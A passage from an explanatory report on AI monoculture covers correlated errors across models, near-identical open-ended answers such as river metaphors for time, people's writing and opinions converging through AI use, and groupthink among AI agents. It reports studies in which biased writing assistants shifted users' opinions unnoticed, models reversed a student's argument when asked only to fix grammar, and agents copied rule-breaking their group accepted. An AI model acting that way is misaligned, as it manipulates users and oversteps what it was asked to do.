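| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SynthAVE, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36–0.42 | 0.26–0.35 |

Using models from different families lowers the correlation every time, but often not by much. Repeated answers from the same model are considerably more correlated. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between them, compared with 0.42 between answers from different models of similar quality. By the formula for equivalent judges, three answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.15 independent opinions, and one answer from each of three different models of similar quality to about 1.63.

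Even a modest gain in independence can improve results. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they did better than any single judge. But Kohli's panel was no better than its best member on one dataset and worse on two others. A second model is most useful when it is about as good as the first. Chen found that majority votes among three models usually did worse than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

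Gorbett and colleagues explain why changing vendors can achieve so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of the false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and using models that each accept only 15% reduces the share to 6.8%. In the experiments, choosing models from different families changed the share by less than one percentage point, and with one of the two methods the share went up. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so a buyer would do better to test particular pairs than to compare company names.

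Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer one way to choose models that make different mistakes. They collected answers to open-ended prompts unrelated to the benchmarks, then measured how much structure two models' answers shared by how well a program could compress them together. Among 38 models, pairs whose answers shared less structure also tended to share fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Teams of five models chosen for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable teams.

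Suppose one of the ten importers adds a second vendor. Both vendors' models get 10% of yes-or-no customs questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The models will both be wrong on 4.6% of questions and both be right on 84.6%. If the firm acts when they agree and calls a lawyer when they don't, it will call the lawyer on about one question in nine. When the models agree, they will be wrong 5.2% of the time. That is about half the error rate of one model alone, but more than four times the 1.2% rate the firm would get if their errors were independent.

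The firm can find some of the remaining errors without knowing the right answers by putting both a claim and its opposite to each model, as Gorbett and colleagues did. If both models rate "a permit is required" and "a permit is not required" as true, they share an error. But if both consistently give the same wrong answer, this check won't detect it, and the firm will ship its goods relying on that answer from both vendors' models.

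## Do models give the same answers to open-ended questions?

Models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended questions. For example, ten importers who each ask a different model for a slogan may get similar slogans, even though the request has no single right answer. People's answers to the same open-ended questions vary more, but researchers disagree about how much more, largely because it is hard to measure how similar two texts are.

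### The Artificial Hivemind

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 models. The settings allowed enough randomness for a model to give 50 quite different answers to the same request.

Models usually gave similar answers to open-ended requests. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, one model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

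Some of the overlap was word for word. When the researchers asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of a phone case.

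In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the 1,250 answers formed just two groups. Answers in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

### What the similarity score measures

The scores come from an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow pointing in some direction, and the usual score, cosine similarity, measures how closely two arrows line up:

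similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, because their arrows point in nearly the same direction. The lists (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0 because their arrows are at right angles.

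Topic, vocabulary, length and format all affect the direction of each text's arrow, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that two texts share 80% of their ideas. Two short, polite English sentences about time will score fairly high even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

### Rechecking the evidence

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original comparison was too weak a test. Sensible answers to the same request will almost always be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, whether people or models write them. The size of the effect depends on the null model, as it does with correlated errors.

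They proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. To find such pairs, they grouped the original researchers' data in two ways, once by embeddings and once by having a language model label each answer's main idea. The typical pair scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, the level that was supposed to indicate convergence.

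This correction shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even when the researchers used a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs of answers that express different ideas. The stricter comparison may be too strict because it uses only model-written answers. If all models share a style that makes different ideas look alike, the comparison doesn't count that similarity as part of the effect.

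Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors about time from 15 models, most of them newer, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They found many comparisons, not just two, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. But 80.5% of the answers used a river. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The claim that the answers formed two groups was therefore wrong, but the models may have been even more uniform on this request than that claim suggested, because one idea dominated and no second one was common.

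Time was also a favorable example, because it produced nearly the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which included love, travel and the internet. But across all 12 topics, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.8, so newer models haven't solved the problem.

The original study also pooled all the answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. The count would be one if each model's answers were distinctive, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. So the models' answers overlap but still differ somewhat from model to model.

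Jiang and colleagues softened some of their wording in an October 2026 version. For example, they no longer refer to the "depth" of the hivemind when discussing the time metaphors, though they still describe a river group and a weaver group.

The biggest gap in the original study is its lack of human answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and a crowd of people might do so nearly as often as the models did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use them as a baseline.

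### Comparing models with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. One was to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. Another was to take a starting word and write a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The third was to name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible.

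For the main comparison, the researchers used seven models from seven developers, so that close relatives wouldn't inflate the similarity. They measured distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means more varied answers:

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
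| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

These differences are large, between 1.4 and 2.2 standard deviations. The shared topic can't explain them, because people and models did the same tests. Shared style can't explain much either, because the models still varied less than people when giving one-word uses for the objects, with an average distance of 0.708 compared with 0.850.

When Wenger and Kenett judged each answer on its own, the models were about as original as people, so a single user wouldn't notice the similarity. In a separate test, the average distance between answers was 0.441 for five versions of Meta's Llama and 0.445 for models from different developers. The sample was small, but the result suggests that adding a second vendor may do even less to vary open-ended answers than to protect against errors.

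The people in this study worked online and could have used chatbots, so the researchers compared their answers with ones that earlier studies had collected in person, before chatbots were common. They found roughly the same amount of variety. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extends the comparison beyond English. It compared answers from 23 models with about 90 human answers in each language, and found that the models' answers clustered more tightly than people's in every language.

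In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name an example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a cheese, and also to pick any word at all. Most models answered each request eight times. Parikh asked for single words so that a program could match the answers without using embeddings.

"Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers about trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of their answers about tools. When any English word was allowed, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Limiting answers to one word doesn't seem to have caused this agreement, because "oak" was just as common when models could answer at any length.

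For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers American students had given in an earlier study. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students'. Only 31% of students answered "oak" first. Students also gave other answers that the models almost never gave. For example, 14% of students named an orange as a fruit, compared with three of the models' 828 answers.

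The comparison is inexact because the students wrote lists, while the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, mostly tested around 2004, and a broader sample of people would probably have varied more. The students did share a default when naming countries, as 66% of them listed the United States, which the models almost never named.

It is harmless for every model to name an oak when asked for a tree, but similar answers matter when people want a range of ideas. Someone who asks three assistants may think they are getting three perspectives when, as Parikh puts it, they are drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. Even the models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree with one another. For example, 91% of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup named mustard.

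### Where the similarity comes from

Jiang and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, because companies keep much of their training secret. They suggest overlapping training data and synthetic data (text that other models wrote) as possible causes.

Word frequency in the data isn't enough to explain the models' favorite answers. Parikh found that the top answer was also the one most common in ordinary text for only 14 of the 96 requests. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but it accounted for only four of the models' 828 vegetables. Among the 122 words that models picked, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text.

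Post-training may also make models' answers more alike. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that it reduces diversity, citing studies in which post-trained models did worse than their base versions at randomness and open-ended creativity. A base model has finished pre-training but not started post-training.

The way models are trained could plausibly lead them to give the same answers. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer. The raters often disagreed, and several answers to a request could be about equally good. Reward models matched the human ratings less well on those answers. If a reward model gives one of several good answers a higher score, the model being trained will learn to favor that answer.

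But most of the similarity seems to appear before this stage. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on answers ranked by preference and then reinforcement learning. Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage, so Parikh could measure how often each copy gave the most common answer among the 105 models:

| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
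|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest increase comes with supervised fine-tuning in all three models. Part of that increase may come from the model learning to answer questions, because a base model only continues text. So Parikh also checked the base models' probabilities. The eventual favorite already ranked first among about six popular answers in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance.

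Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested the same idea by controlling what a model learned. They fine-tuned a base version of Llama on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed it how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 covered the five topics they planned to test or used the comparisons they expected. The model still developed a favorite comparison for four of the five topics, including a river for time.

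They then tried to change which comparisons the model used most. In one version of the training data, they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time in exactly the same words, the model didn't use the sandwich and most often compared time to a river. But when they added one example of a comparison the model already favored, it used that comparison in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic.

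Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and strengthen a preference from pre-training. They also conclude that it can't introduce a new one, which is a little too strong, because the model did learn an odd metaphor for time after five to seven repetitions. Their main conclusion has better support from a test without fine-tuning. When they asked Llama's base model to complete a metaphor about time, it used anything from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the request, as a chatbot might, it chose a river 87% of the time.

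Given the same opening, the base versions of OLMo and Qwen compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers, respectively. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. These results cover only small models and five topics, but they show that models from different developers can favor the same comparisons before post-training.

"Serendipity" fits this account less well. The largest OLMo base model never gave the word in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Parikh searched the fine-tuning data and found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these were synthetic examples of a model using a random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. The synthetic data may have made the word a common answer, although later training made it less frequent.

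The answers that models share may originate in pre-training, but what a developer does afterwards has a large effect on how often users see them. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 from the same base. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times for 35 of the 96 requests, while V3.2 did so for only seven and was one of the least conventional models in the census.

### Can a prompt restore variety?

Jiang and colleagues argued that developers would need to fix the problem during training, partly because the sampling method they used to increase variety had done little. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one method's failure doesn't show that others would fail, and that nobody had shown that this method increases variety. They tried rewording the request instead, for example by telling the model to be a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would write and then do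 something different.

All five rewordings made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. With the poet instruction, one measure of how many different directions the answers took rose from about 44 to 120. The share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of those a language model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. An effective number of 4 means the answers are as varied as they would be with four equally common ideas. Much of the new variety may therefore be in wording.

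Wenger and Kenett also got more varied answers by changing the prompt, but people's answers still varied more. When they told models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score, the average distance between models' suggested uses for an object rose from 0.459 to 0.576, compared with 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the increase may have come simply from giving an unusual instruction.

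Changing the prompt can also move models from one shared favorite answer to another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, three times as many as when he asked for any fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits made up 84%. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still mostly proposed digital technology.

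Measures of diversity can miss similarities between answers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching materials written by models with those written by human experts. Prompts and post-training meant to increase diversity raised the diversity scores, but they also made the materials rely even more on teaching practices that the models already overused. A teacher could get ten lessons with different topics and wording that all ask students to do the same kind of work.

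An importer that asks for an unusual slogan may well get one that stands out from its competitors', but if all ten importers use the same instruction, their slogans may end up similar again.

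## Do people who use the same models come to think and write alike?

In experiments, people who take ideas from a model usually produce more similar work than people who don't use AI. Having a model polish a text also makes writing styles more similar and sometimes changes what the text argues. Biased writing assistants can shift people's opinions, and many people accept a model's answer when it is wrong. Models can still give similar answers without making their users alike, because people can edit, reject or ignore the suggestions.

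### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence starting idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Of those with access to AI, 88% asked for at least one idea. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

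Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9.0% for usefulness, which included how well a story suited its audience and how likely a publisher was to want it. Writers who scored as less creative on the test of naming ten unrelated words gained most. When they had five ideas, readers rated their stories up to 26.6% better written, about level with those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

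The assisted stories were also more alike. On an embedding-based scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one idea and by 0.72 points when they had access to five. These increases are small, but the unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. The assisted stories were about 5% more similar to the AI's ideas than the unassisted ones, so writers seem to have stayed close to the suggestions. Offering more ideas did little to restore variety, probably because they all came from the same model.

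Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) recounts a more extreme case from a 2025 brainstorming study, in which nine people who asked ChatGPT to help them invent a toy all gave their toys the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

### Why estimates of the effect differ

Two research teams have pooled the experiments on this question and reached quite different estimates. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) analyzed 61 effects from 19 studies and called the average homogenizing effect small. A shorter paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports it as 0.334 standard deviations. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI raised the creativity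 of individuals' work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of the group's work by 0.86.

If we picked one assisted and one unassisted piece of work at random, the assisted piece would be the more similar to its own group 59% of the time under the smaller estimate and 73% under the larger one, assuming normally distributed scores. If AI had no effect, this would happen half the time.

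The larger estimate rests on much less evidence. Hatmi attributes it to 379 experimental conditions, but Holzner and colleagues analyzed 127 effects from 28 studies. Only six of those effects, from four studies, concerned diversity. The six counted about equally, so a single extreme result had a lot of influence. Without that result, the estimate falls to 0.66. The diversity estimate also omits an 844-person experiment that studied diversity.

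One of the four studies may not belong with the others. It involved 59 people and 60 models, and Holzner and colleagues' classification suggests that it compared stories by people with stories by models. Such comparisons can find very large differences, but they don't measure how a model affects its users. For example, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI-generated with human-generated ideas in five datasets and found differences of 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations.

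Convergence also depends on the kind of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more of it when people solved a defined problem than when they did open-ended exercises. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example of a defined problem and listing uses for a paperclip as an open-ended exercise. Two of Holzner and colleagues' four diversity studies asked people for research proposals or business concepts, which are closer to the transportation problem.

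Estimates of homogenization can differ even for the same texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed Doshi and Hauser's stories with three embedding models. The effect of access to one AI idea on the stories' similarity ranged from 0.29 to 1.03 standard deviations, depending on the embedding model and on whether they compared each story with the group's average or with every other story.

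The smaller estimate is a better guide to the typical effect because it draws on many more studies. The larger one may be more accurate for business ideas. Hatmi concludes that AI reduces a group's diversity three times as much as it increases individual creativity, but the evidence doesn't support so exact a ratio. The gain in creativity alone could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.53.

### Supplying ideas or polishing them

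Using AI after having an idea seems to do much less harm to variety than asking it for the idea. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity*, asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors and explain them. Some worked without AI. Others received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, or thought of their own metaphor and received help only with explaining it. These are the average similarities between each metaphor and the center of its group, so a lower number means more variety:

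| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions made both groups' metaphors more alike. When writers supplied their own metaphors, there was no clear loss of variety.

Dong and Yakura found that without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, perhaps because they could draw on comparisons from other languages. They did not detect this difference when participants had AI suggestions, but their direct test of whether AI had narrowed the gap was inconclusive. The evidence that AI cancels the benefit of a diverse group is therefore weaker than the evidence that it makes everyone's metaphors more alike.

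The results changed when the researchers analyzed the metaphors together with their explanations. By this measure, AI users who had thought of their own metaphors also wrote more alike than people who wrote without AI. They had kept their own ideas but explained them in a more similar style.

Individuals still have a reason to ask AI for ideas, because a separate group of 351 people generally rated the writing more highly when AI had suggested the metaphor. An employer who rewards each person's best single idea would therefore encourage people to ask AI for ideas, which is the use that narrows the group's ideas most. Replacing the writers with AI models wouldn't help, because models simulating people with the same backgrounds produced less varied metaphors than any of the human groups.

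The effect may also outlast the use of AI. Dolan reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer looked at the few studies that later gave people new creative tasks, and the results suggested that the convergence carried over. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Mistaking text length for similarity

Some reports that people have begun to write more alike since ChatGPT's release may reflect changes in how much they write. Liu reported that conservatives' comments in one Reddit forum became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments in another changed much less. When Liu and Shu reexamined those 6.06 million comments, they found that most of that difference came from the length of the comments.

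The original study used DeBERTa, a language model that its developers hadn't trained to judge whether texts are similar. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments and cut them to various lengths. The average similarity rose from 0.904 when they kept ten words of each comment to 0.968 when they kept 150. This increase was eight times as large as the change that Liu had reported among conservatives.

Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The similarity score fell with the word count and then leveled off. Because the original analysis extrapolated the earlier decline, the leveling looked like a sudden rise in similarity. To test this explanation, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals.

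The same problem can arise when texts get longer. On two technical Stack Exchange sites, where people answer one another's questions, similarity seemed to rise by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. But answers also grew longer over that period, and random answers of the same lengths showed an even larger rise.

Liu and Shu then rated 31 studies for the risk that text length had distorted their results, and found at least a medium risk in ten. These include a 2025 comparison of college admission essays by people and models, a 2025 study of essay writing in which the groups wrote different amounts, and studies of how petitions, online reviews and admission essays changed over time. A high rating means only that distortion is possible, and checking for it would require reanalyzing the study's data.

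Doshi and Hauser's result held up under this check. Their AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer than the others, but they were more alike under all three embedding models. With DeBERTa, adjusting for length left an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Random assignment also protects an experiment from the slow changes that affect an online forum. The length problem therefore casts much more doubt on claims about whole websites than on the main experimental finding.

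News can also make it look as if AI is causing people to write alike. In Liu and Shu's data, comments became more similar in weeks with major political events because people were discussing the same thing. The largest jump in similarity in the liberal forum came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel. A researcher who only compared comments from before and after ChatGPT could attribute such jumps to AI.

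### Writing outside the laboratory

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the complexity of people's writing varied, rather than using similarity scores, in its main analysis. The study covered about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers.

Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts it was already declining, but then fell nearly three times as fast. In local news it dropped at once, but the data ended only a year later, and the share of articles that seemed AI-written didn't reliably predict the change. On Reddit, AI use did predict later changes, but the test looked back over 20 months in a series only 83 months long. With so little data for so many possible delays, the Reddit result is weak evidence that AI caused the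 decline.

There is better evidence that polishing directly reduces variation in writing. In one study, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Variation in complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the model and the texts. The result doesn't show how many people accept such rewrites in practice, but widespread polishing would plausibly make published writing more uniform.

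*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of convergence in full-length scientific papers. It analyzed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction between 1982 and 2026. The papers became harder to read, but their vocabulary grew more varied and their sentence rhythm didn't become more uniform. The shift toward denser writing also began before language models were available for writing papers.

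Two papers can each use a varied vocabulary and still resemble each other. Kosch and colleagues tested convergence most directly by measuring how often papers shared phrases. Shared phrasing began to increase in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and had returned to its historical level by 2026. This is good evidence against lasting convergence at this conference. It doesn't contradict the decline that Sourati and colleagues found in abstracts, which are the most heavily edited part of a paper.

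Authors may also be avoiding words that people associate with AI. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common in scientific writing after ChatGPT's release. In the conference papers, such words peaked around 2024 and then declined. Kosch and colleagues cite other research in which several of these words declined sharply once people recognized them as signs of AI, while less conspicuous ones, such as "significant", kept rising. The decline may instead have happened because newer models use the conspicuous words less. But if authors are removing these words, they are removing only the parts of an AI style that they notice.

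That style can also spread to people who aren't using AI at the time. Another study that Kosch and colleagues cite found that the same words became more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts. Speakers could have learned them from a chatbot, from colleagues, or from reading AI-assisted papers, so social influence may spread a habit that began with a common cause.

### When editing changes the argument

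A shared style can be useful. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) acknowledge in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* that a standard language can reduce prejudice against people who write in a nonstandard dialect. They treat similarity in perspective and reasoning separately from similarity in style, and these are closer to what worries people about groupthink.

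Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 participants, chosen at random, use a chatbot. About half of those 55 had the chatbot write much of their essay, and this group produced nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. They were also more likely to say that their essay was less creative and didn't sound like them.

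This doesn't prove that the chatbot made people neutral. The researchers randomly assigned access to it, but participants decided how much to use it, and people without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Twelve of the 55 participants refused to have it generate their essay.

The researchers' analysis of editing avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and had models from three companies revise them using feedback from a human expert. The students had revised the same drafts themselves, and their changes were smaller and went in many different directions. The models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays in the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

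This seems to conflict with the finding of Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues that rewriting largely preserves meaning. In 87% of their comparisons, the original and the rewrite had a similarity score above 0.95. But a text can keep almost all its content and still reach a different conclusion. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars. A model meant to correct only the grammar changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The claim is reversed, but the topic and most of the words are the same, so an embedding-based similarity score might barely drop.

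Similar changes may already affect professional judgments. Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for a major 2026 machine learning conference, 21% of which an earlier analysis had classified as AI-generated. The reviews classified as AI-generated put less weight on clarity and significance than human-written ones, and their scores averaged a full point higher. Reviewers who use AI may have judged papers differently anyway. But if AI caused even part of the difference, it led reviewers who never spoke to one another to judge papers by the same altered criteria.

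### Moving opinions in the same direction

Writing assistants can change what people think as well as what they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI assistant that he had biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

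*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. As people wrote about social issues, an assistant offered them biased autocomplete suggestions. The opinions they expressed in a later survey moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and most of them didn't realize the assistant was biased.

Biased AI autocomplete shifted people's opinions on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Their opinions shifted even if they hadn't accepted the suggested text, and warning them about possible bias made little difference. Checking a finished essay for AI-written sentences would therefore miss some of the autocomplete's influence.

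The researchers biased these assistants on purpose, so the experiments show that a biased assistant can shift people's opinions, but not how far ordinary chatbots do. They also don't show that people's opinions become more alike, because moving toward the assistant's position doesn't always bring people closer together. Suppose two people rate a policy 2 and 4 out of 5, and the assistant's position is 5. If each moves up by half a point, they end at 2.5 and 4.5, still 2 points apart. If each moves a quarter of the way toward the assistant's position, they end at 2.75 and 4.25, which are 1.5 points apart.

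Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, use the second pattern in a mathematical model of writing style. Each author has a preferred style and feels some pressure, λ, to adopt the model's style. If the model stays the same, the author eventually settles at

final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

If λ is 0.25 for everyone, the differences between any two writers' styles shrink by a quarter. They disappear only if λ is 1. If the model also learns from the writers, the style they move toward can change, but with the same λ for everyone, the remaining differences are just as large. Personalized models can preserve more variety by learning from each writer separately. The paper tests this theory only on simulated data, but the theory illustrates how people can share a model for years without becoming identical.

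A shared assistant can do damage even when it doesn't make opinions more alike. If it pushes everyone's estimate half a point too high, the group's average will be too high by the same amount, and asking more people who use it won't correct the error. The problem can even be harder to notice when opinions vary, because the group still seems to disagree plenty.

### Accepting a wrong answer

When a question has a right answer, the danger is that many people will accept the same wrong one. Hatmi summarizes a 2026 preprint by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants, in which people followed the AI's recommendation 79.8% of the time even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by 14. People became more confident in both cases.

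Wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 14 points even though four in five people followed it, probably because many of them would have been wrong anyway or because some people didn't consult the AI. The 79.8% therefore overstates how often the AI turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It may still be the more relevant figure for monoculture, because people who would have made different mistakes could now all make the same one.

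AI can worsen the work of experienced professionals too. Hatmi also describes a study of 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. AI improved the quality of their work by 40% on tasks the model handled well, but lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond its abilities. A firm that tested AI only on the first kind of task would see a large improvement and would not learn that AI can lower performance on other tasks.

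These rates come from experiments, and a compliance officer whose mistake could get the firm fined might check more carefully. Suppose the model gives the officers at all ten importers the same wrong answer about a customs rule, and each officer independently has an 80% chance of following it. On average, eight of the ten firms would ship without a permit, and there would be about an 11% chance that all ten did. If confidence rises as it did in Shaw and Nave's study, the officers who were wrong would also feel surer of their decision than if they had never asked the model.

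## Do AI agents working together show groupthink?

AI agents that read one another's messages often follow the majority, weaken the best answer in the group and copy rule-breaking that the group has accepted. This behavior resembles groupthink and normalization of deviance, although agents have no careers or friendships to protect. Some of their conformity may be a sensible use of other agents' answers as evidence, but not all of it can be, because labels that carry no information also change how much they conform.

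### How agents influence one another

The ten importers never met, so their shared mistake had a common cause. Now suppose one importer has four agents discuss a customs rule. The agents influence one another only through text. Before an agent writes, the software adds the other agents' messages to its model's input.

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), each agent first gives its opinion without seeing the others'. The agents then announce their opinions to the group in random order. In each of four rounds of discussion, every agent speaks once and can revise its opinion. The software then picks one agent at random to report the team's answer.

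The agents' initial private opinions help researchers tell whether a mistake came from a common cause or from social influence. If all four agents were wrong before they spoke, influence can't have caused the mistake. If three were right and the team still ends up wrong, influence probably did cause it. Unlike historians studying Kennedy's advisers, researchers can also run the same agents again without the discussion.

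### Looking for groupthink by name

In *GILCID*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents for groupthink using methods modeled on experiments with people. Their five measures cover pressure to conform, group polarization (discussion pushes members toward more extreme versions of their existing views) and the spiral of silence (people with minority views stop voicing them). They found human-like groupthink in the agents, with systematic shifts in their decisions and stated positions. They also examined the roles of task type, group size and authority, and proposed two remedies that don't require retraining the models.

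This supports "groupthink" only in a loose sense. Janis didn't consider a few symptoms enough, and polarization wasn't on his list. The human explanation for silence is also hard to apply to AI agents. *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the theory attributes people's silence to fear of isolation, so researchers have to ask whether statistical text generation alone could produce the same pattern. It might, since a model trained on human conversations could continue a friendly, one-sided discussion by agreeing.

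### Following the majority

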